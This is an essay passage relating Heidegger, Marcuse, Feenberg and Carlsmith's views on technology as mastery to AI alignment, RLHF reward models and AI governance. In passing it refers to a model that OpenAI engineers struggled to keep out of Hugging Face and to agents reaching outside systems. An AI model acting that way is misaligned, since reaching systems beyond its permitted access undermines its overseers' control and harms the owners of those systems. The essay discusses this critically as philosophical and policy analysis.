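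AlgorithmWatch's own proposals begin with present harms but aren't limited to them. The organization develops assessments of how a system affects people's fundamental rights, and says it is willing to borrow forecasting methods as long as numbers don't replace principles. Its study of chatbots during elections in Germany and Switzerland found that safeguards against misinformation failed to recognize and protect regional candidates. An alignment researcher would recognize this problem, in which a safeguard works in the cases its developers thought of but fails in others.

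Some rules would serve both purposes directly. If companies had to record which outside systems their agents can reach and what the agents do there, investigators could more easily trace an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The same records could help a woman find out which files an agent had read before rejecting her loan application.

Bristow and colleagues also recommend making different teams or government departments responsible for different harms. This partly answers AlgorithmWatch's objection to longtermist arithmetic, because an office for discrimination with its own budget and legal duties doesn't have to prove that its cases outweigh human extinction. Someone still has to divide the money between the offices. AlgorithmWatch would leave that to a parliament, where a member who wants to spend most of the budget on preventing extinction would have to persuade colleagues whose constituents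 are losing their jobs.

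## Technology as mastery in Heidegger, Marcuse and Feenberg

A politician who wants to spend money on preventing extinction and one who would rather spend it on fixing biased welfare software both want people to have better control of AI. Some philosophers think this urge to master technology is part of the problem, and alignment research looks like a very pure case of it.

The idea of technology as mastery comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. His student Herbert Marcuse gave it a political form, and Marcuse's student Andrew Feenberg turned it into an argument for better design. Heidegger and Marcuse parted on bad terms. Abromeit's *Marcuse and Phenomenology* describes how Heidegger embraced National Socialism in May 1933 and used his position as rector of the University of Freiburg to lend it legitimacy, while Marcuse applied for a job at the Institute for Social Research,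 the home of the Marxist thinkers known as the Frankfurt School. Heidegger's politics don't settle whether he was right about technology.

### Everything on call

Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays*, starts from the accepted definition of technology as a human activity and a means to an end. He calls this definition correct but thinks it hides what matters. If technology is only a means, our only task is to handle it properly, and "the will to mastery becomes all the more urgent" as technology threatens to slip out of control. The remark describes the mood of much alignment research rather well, though he published the essay in 1954, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed.

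Heidegger proposes that technology is also a way in which things appear to people. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy. Modern mining makes a stretch of land appear as a coal deposit. A wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine for centuries and left the river as it was, whereas a hydroelectric plant turns it into a supplier of water pressure. He anticipates the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and answers that it is now an object for tour groups to inspect.

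Heidegger uses "enframing" for the way of seeing in which everything appears as a resource to order and use. He calls things seen this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock kept ready for use. Enframing extends to people, as when managers talk about human resources or a clinic's supply of patients. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) adds the example of people who take holidays to recharge their batteries and be more productive when they return.

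### Whether a reward score is a case of enframing

Strictly speaking, a loss function (the formula that measures a model's errors so that training can reduce them) is not a case of Enframing. Heidegger says that machines are no more "cases and kinds of Enframing" than the man at the switchboard is, and the same applies to a formula. Nor does using mathematics determine whether thinking is mere calculation. In a passage that Wilberg quotes in *As Sutras de Heidegger*, Heidegger says that thinking can be mere calculation without any numbers or computers. A manager who only ever asks how to get more out of her staff is calculating in this sense, while a mathematician puzzling over a loss function may not be.

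A better question is whether the people who use reward scores come to see things as resources. Heidegger describes a forester who walks the same path as his grandfather but now works for the timber industry, whether he knows it or not. The industry needs wood to make paper, publishers need paper for newspapers, and the newspapers produce public opinion on demand. RLHF has a similar chain, from a rater's judgment to a product that a company sells by the month. The rater's judgment is raw material in this chain, although she may still judge carefully and the product may still be good.

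Heman Shakeri, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, has made the most detailed attempt to apply Heidegger to these methods. *The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) discusses squared error, a common loss function. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want answers of 100 words and half want 900. A model that predicts the preferred length with the least squared error will predict 500, which nobody wants. Its average squared error is 400², or 160,000, compared with 320,000 if it predicted either 100 or 900. Shakeri compares this to what Heidegger called "leveling", in which anonymous public opinion reduces everyone's possibilities to an average.

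He then claims that RLHF perfects this leveling by making a model speak in the average voice of its raters. The mathematics doesn't fit this very well. With a light penalty, RLHF turns a 60/40 split among raters into a 98/2 split in the model's answers, so the model almost always gives the answer that most raters preferred, rather than a blend that none of them wanted. The minority doesn't get its preferred answer in either case, but under RLHF the majority does. Shakeri also says that the model answers to its raters instead of to truth, which is too strong, because developers often ask raters to judge whether an answer is true.

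Shakeri's remarks on the softmax formula are more useful. Softmax turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one, so each score matters only in relation to the others. Shakeri discusses its role inside language models, but the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models has the same form. A rater who finds both answers disgraceful can therefore produce the same data as one who finds both excellent. Shakeri complains that things have to be comparable in order to count, which is a fair description of what happens to the rater's opinion. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made a closely related point about incomparable options without drawing on Heidegger.

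Shakeri calls his method an interpretive mapping and denies that softmax is literally a structure of human existence. He doesn't offer the mapping as a rival to statistical explanations of why models fail, and he accepts that RLHF often has legitimate aims. He also says in his introduction that he isn't trying to prescribe solutions.

His conclusions are much bolder. He calls alignment a "pseudo-problem" that disappears once we treat AI as equipment, like a hammer, and calibrate it to serve the person responsible for using it. But calibrating a system to serve someone reliably is close to what Christiano means by alignment, so the problem remains. OpenAI's engineers had trouble keeping a model out of Hugging Face whether or not they thought of it as a mind. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Heidegger's essay, in which he warns that technology has the worst hold on us when we regard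 it as neutral.

Shakeri also argues that any irreversible decision needs a human who would suffer from getting it wrong. The requirement is sensible, but putting a person in charge doesn't always satisfy it. A bank employee who approves an AI system's refusal of a customer's loan application has very little at stake.

### Values added at the end

In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) keeps Heidegger's idea that a way of seeing the world precedes modern machines, and quotes him on how modern man takes everything as raw material for production. But Marcuse also asks whose interests this way of seeing serves. He admits that a computer can work equally well for a capitalist or a socialist administration. Modern science describes nature as matter without purposes of its own, which people can use for almost any end. Marcuse thinks this apparent neutrality is political, because it suits a society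 that likewise treats workers as interchangeable units of labour time.

He also argues that in such a society, once science has separated facts from purposes, justice and peace can no longer be considered objective and become "matters of preference". Sixty years later, Smart and colleagues found that 82 percent of the papers in their sample used preferences as a stand-in for values.

*Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, a *Radical Philosophy* essay on left-wing critiques of AI, quotes Marcuse's best-known claim about technology. He argued that interests of domination "enter the very construction of the technical apparatus" rather than being imposed on technology afterwards and from outside.

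This claim poses a problem for a method in which developers build a model first and give it values later. The final stage of training InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computation OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. By then the company had already decided to build one general system instead of many specialized ones, to make it so large that few others could afford to copy it, and to rent out access to it. Raters could make the model more polite and more truthful but could not change any of those decisions.

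Marcuse's claim is much more convincing if it means that the important decisions about ownership and purpose come before anyone mentions values, because companies don't ask their raters to judge business plans. If it means that early training fixes how a model behaves, it is largely wrong. OpenAI's contractors preferred a small model with preference training to one more than a hundred times larger without it, and Kronlund-Drouault, working alone, made some progress towards a Marxist chatbot.

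Marcuse's view of neutrality also applies to RLHF, which can use almost any set of rankings, whether they come from a company's contractors, a sample of the public or a political group. A defender would call this a virtue because it leaves the choice of values to society. Marcuse could answer that in our present society the model's owner makes that choice, and a method with no values of its own suits the owner well. Both descriptions are accurate, which suggests that critics should care less about the algorithm than about who supplies the rankings.

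Marcuse is less helpful to someone deciding whether to improve a flawed system. *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?* describes a professor whose head disappeared whenever he used a virtual background on Zoom, because the software didn't recognize the face of someone who wasn't white. Developers could fix this by making the software better at recognizing such faces, but that might also help the police watch the people it had overlooked. Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, point out that Marcuse hardly discussed specific technologies, beyond passing references to things like cars and televisions, and had no account of how a different society would come about. They add that he opposed rule by technical thinking rather than technology as such.

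Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the Frankfurt School, thought Marcuse's hope for a new kind of science was utopian. According to Delanty and Harris, he argued in 1968 that technology is a means of controlling nature and is fairly neutral within that domain, but becomes ideology when technical solutions replace political decisions. An alignment researcher could easily adopt this position, treating detecting whether a model is lying as a technical job and deciding what it should refuse to do as a political one. Delanty and Harris think the rise of social media has made Habermas's division obsolete, because technology is now part of how people communicate. Chatbots strengthen their point, but the division still applies to some tasks, such as checking a program for a hidden backdoor.

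### Designs that people can change

In *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, Feenberg finds an ambiguity in Marcuse. If science and technology merely rationalize the interests of one class, opponents of that class would have to reject science and technology too, and perhaps return to religion or a simpler life. Marcuse did not want this, because he still counted on technology to end scarcity.

Feenberg avoids this problem by looking at how people choose between designs. Technical principles usually allow several workable designs, and the choice depends on which groups have the power to define the problem. A machine can therefore embody its owners' interests, as Marcuse thought, but other people can still change it.

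Feenberg gives the example of boilers on nineteenth-century American steamboats, which kept exploding although engineers knew how to make safer ones. Passengers went on buying tickets, and the shipowners took this as a sign of confidence. After Congress finally imposed effective rules in 1852, safety became part of what counted as a good boiler rather than an expensive extra. Buying a ticket had shown that passengers wanted to travel, but not that they accepted the risk of an explosion. Similarly, a thumbs-up for a chatbot doesn't show that the user accepts its risks.

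Heidegger offers no such remedy. "Human activity can never directly counter this danger", he writes, and he looks instead to reflection and perhaps to art, though he says no one can tell whether art can help. On his account, people who made a steamboat's boiler safer would still be treating the river as a route and the passengers as freight, and letting the public choose a chatbot's rules would only involve more people in exercising control. Feenberg thinks it matters a great deal who has that control, so he can distinguish better alignment from worse.

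Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution offers some evidence for Feenberg's view. The models trained on the public's rules and on the company's rules performed equally well, so performance did not determine the choice between them. But the participants only chose rules for a chatbot that Anthropic had already decided to build. A thorough reform would involve people earlier. For example, deaf patients would help decide whether a hospital should replace its interpreters with software that translates sign language, whereas RLHF would only let them say which of two translations was better.

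This approach has its own difficulties. A legislature could overrule the shipowners to protect steamboat passengers, but people who use a closed model can't change its design and may have no public body that will. People can also ask for things that harm them, as users did in the more disempowering conversations with Claude, which they rated highly. And if advanced AI needs enormous data centres, as Winner thought nuclear power needed central management, some of its politics may be impossible to change through redesign.

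### Whether the critique proves too much

Heidegger's examples of enframing include dams, coal mines, modern farming, forestry, newspapers, airliners and physics. If these all involve the same way of seeing, so does a factory that makes insulin. Enframing then gives us no reason to object to alignment research in particular, and it doesn't help us choose between a chatbot that lies and one that doesn't.

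It is also hard to say what would count as evidence against the theory. Shakeri considers several technical improvements, including models that predict two separate possibilities instead of their average, methods that measure a model's uncertainty, and training that limits how differently a system treats two groups. He welcomes all of them but concludes that they remain within enframing, because they improve calculation without questioning it. Any technical improvement will involve calculation, so none could prove him wrong.

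Heidegger's defenders can reply that he never condemned engineering. He says technology isn't demonic, and he rejects cursing it as firmly as pursuing it blindly. Thomson, in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, reads him as asking us to step back, at least briefly, from the demand that we gain control of these technologies before it is too late. This request is reasonable and makes the theory less sweeping. But after stepping back, an engineer still has to decide whether to train her model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, and Heidegger can't guide that decision.

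Perhaps we should judge a way of seeing by what it helps people notice, since it isn't a scientific hypothesis. Shakeri mentions researchers who want people to have a right to human review of automated decisions, and takes their work as a sign that justice may need something other than optimization. A welfare office could fairly easily study whether such a right does any good by offering human review in some districts before others and counting how many wrongly refused claims get corrected in each.

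Declining to shape a system also has consequences. Unlike a river, which remains a river if people leave it alone, a language model left alone after its first round of training imitates whatever text the company collected. In OpenAI's tests on tasks such as summarizing, GPT-3 made things up about twice as often as InstructGPT, a version trained further with human feedback. A developer who refuses on principle to choose a model's values leaves that choice to the people who wrote most of its training data.

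Refusing to build the model would be more consistent. Yudkowsky wants the world to do this for the most powerful systems, though for very different reasons. But a worldwide ban needs inspectors, treaties and penalties, so even people who wanted to give up mastering AI would have to control one another a great deal.

### Joe Carlsmith on the wish for control

Joe Carlsmith, who thinks advanced AI might kill everyone, has also scrutinized the wish for control. In January 2024 he began publishing *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of ten essays. That October, while working at Open Philanthropy, he lectured on the subject to Stanford's course on alignment research. His shortest case for worrying, in the first essay, is that AGI would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans. He admits that this argument is far from airtight.

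Carlsmith then asks what attitude the worry encourages. He uses the term "deep atheism" for a fundamental mistrust of both nature and intelligence, and his main example is Yudkowsky. On this view, nothing in the universe ensures that things go well for us, and a smarter being won't necessarily be kinder. Trusting neither nature nor other minds can tempt us to conclude that we had better control everything ourselves. Carlsmith points out that in Yudkowsky's story, humans and AI systems both aim to steer the universe and differ mainly in what they would do with it.

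The same reasoning can also apply to other people. Yudkowsky argues that a small error in an AI system's values could be disastrous if the system pursued them with enormous power. But your neighbour's values differ from yours too, and with the same power she might create a world you would hate. Followed far enough, the argument leaves nobody to trust except yourself. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He infers that the danger from AI is largely an extreme version of an old problem, how to balance power between people who want different things. Ethical and political traditions already offer a good deal on this, including tolerance and respect for other people's boundaries. Humans don't have to remake everything to suit their own values, as the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips does.

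Carlsmith also considers whether shaping another being's values is tyranny. C.S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* that it must be, if those doing the shaping don't believe in an objective morality. Carlsmith mostly disagrees, partly because creating Bob instead of Alice is different from brainwashing Alice until she resembles Bob. By that distinction, training a new model looks more like creating Bob, while retraining one with settled values looks more like brainwashing Alice, if a model can be wronged at all.

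Carlsmith would like people to be gentle towards AI systems, animals and other beings unlike themselves, but he doesn't think gentleness is always safe. He cites Timothy Treadwell, the subject of Werner Herzog's film *Grizzly Man*, who tried to be gentle with wild bears and was killed and eaten by one. In the last essay of the series, Carlsmith praises some kinds of control, in case readers have become too suspicious of it.

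Carlsmith thinks a concrete prediction about whether advanced AI will kill people matters more than any philosophical outlook, and that a fundamentalist Christian and a deep ecologist could both act on it. He differs sharply here from Heidegger, who wrote that the threat doesn't come in the first instance from potentially lethal machines. Carlsmith also worries that people enjoy arguing about AI in grand ideological terms because it lets them avoid the technical problems.

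He also describes where a set of ideas tends to lead without claiming that Yudkowsky follows it all the way there. The essays offer no evidence about how many alignment researchers are drawn to these ideas, and much of their daily work doesn't require them to be. For example, an engineer who wants an agent to stay out of other companies' servers may have no wish to shape the rest of the universe.
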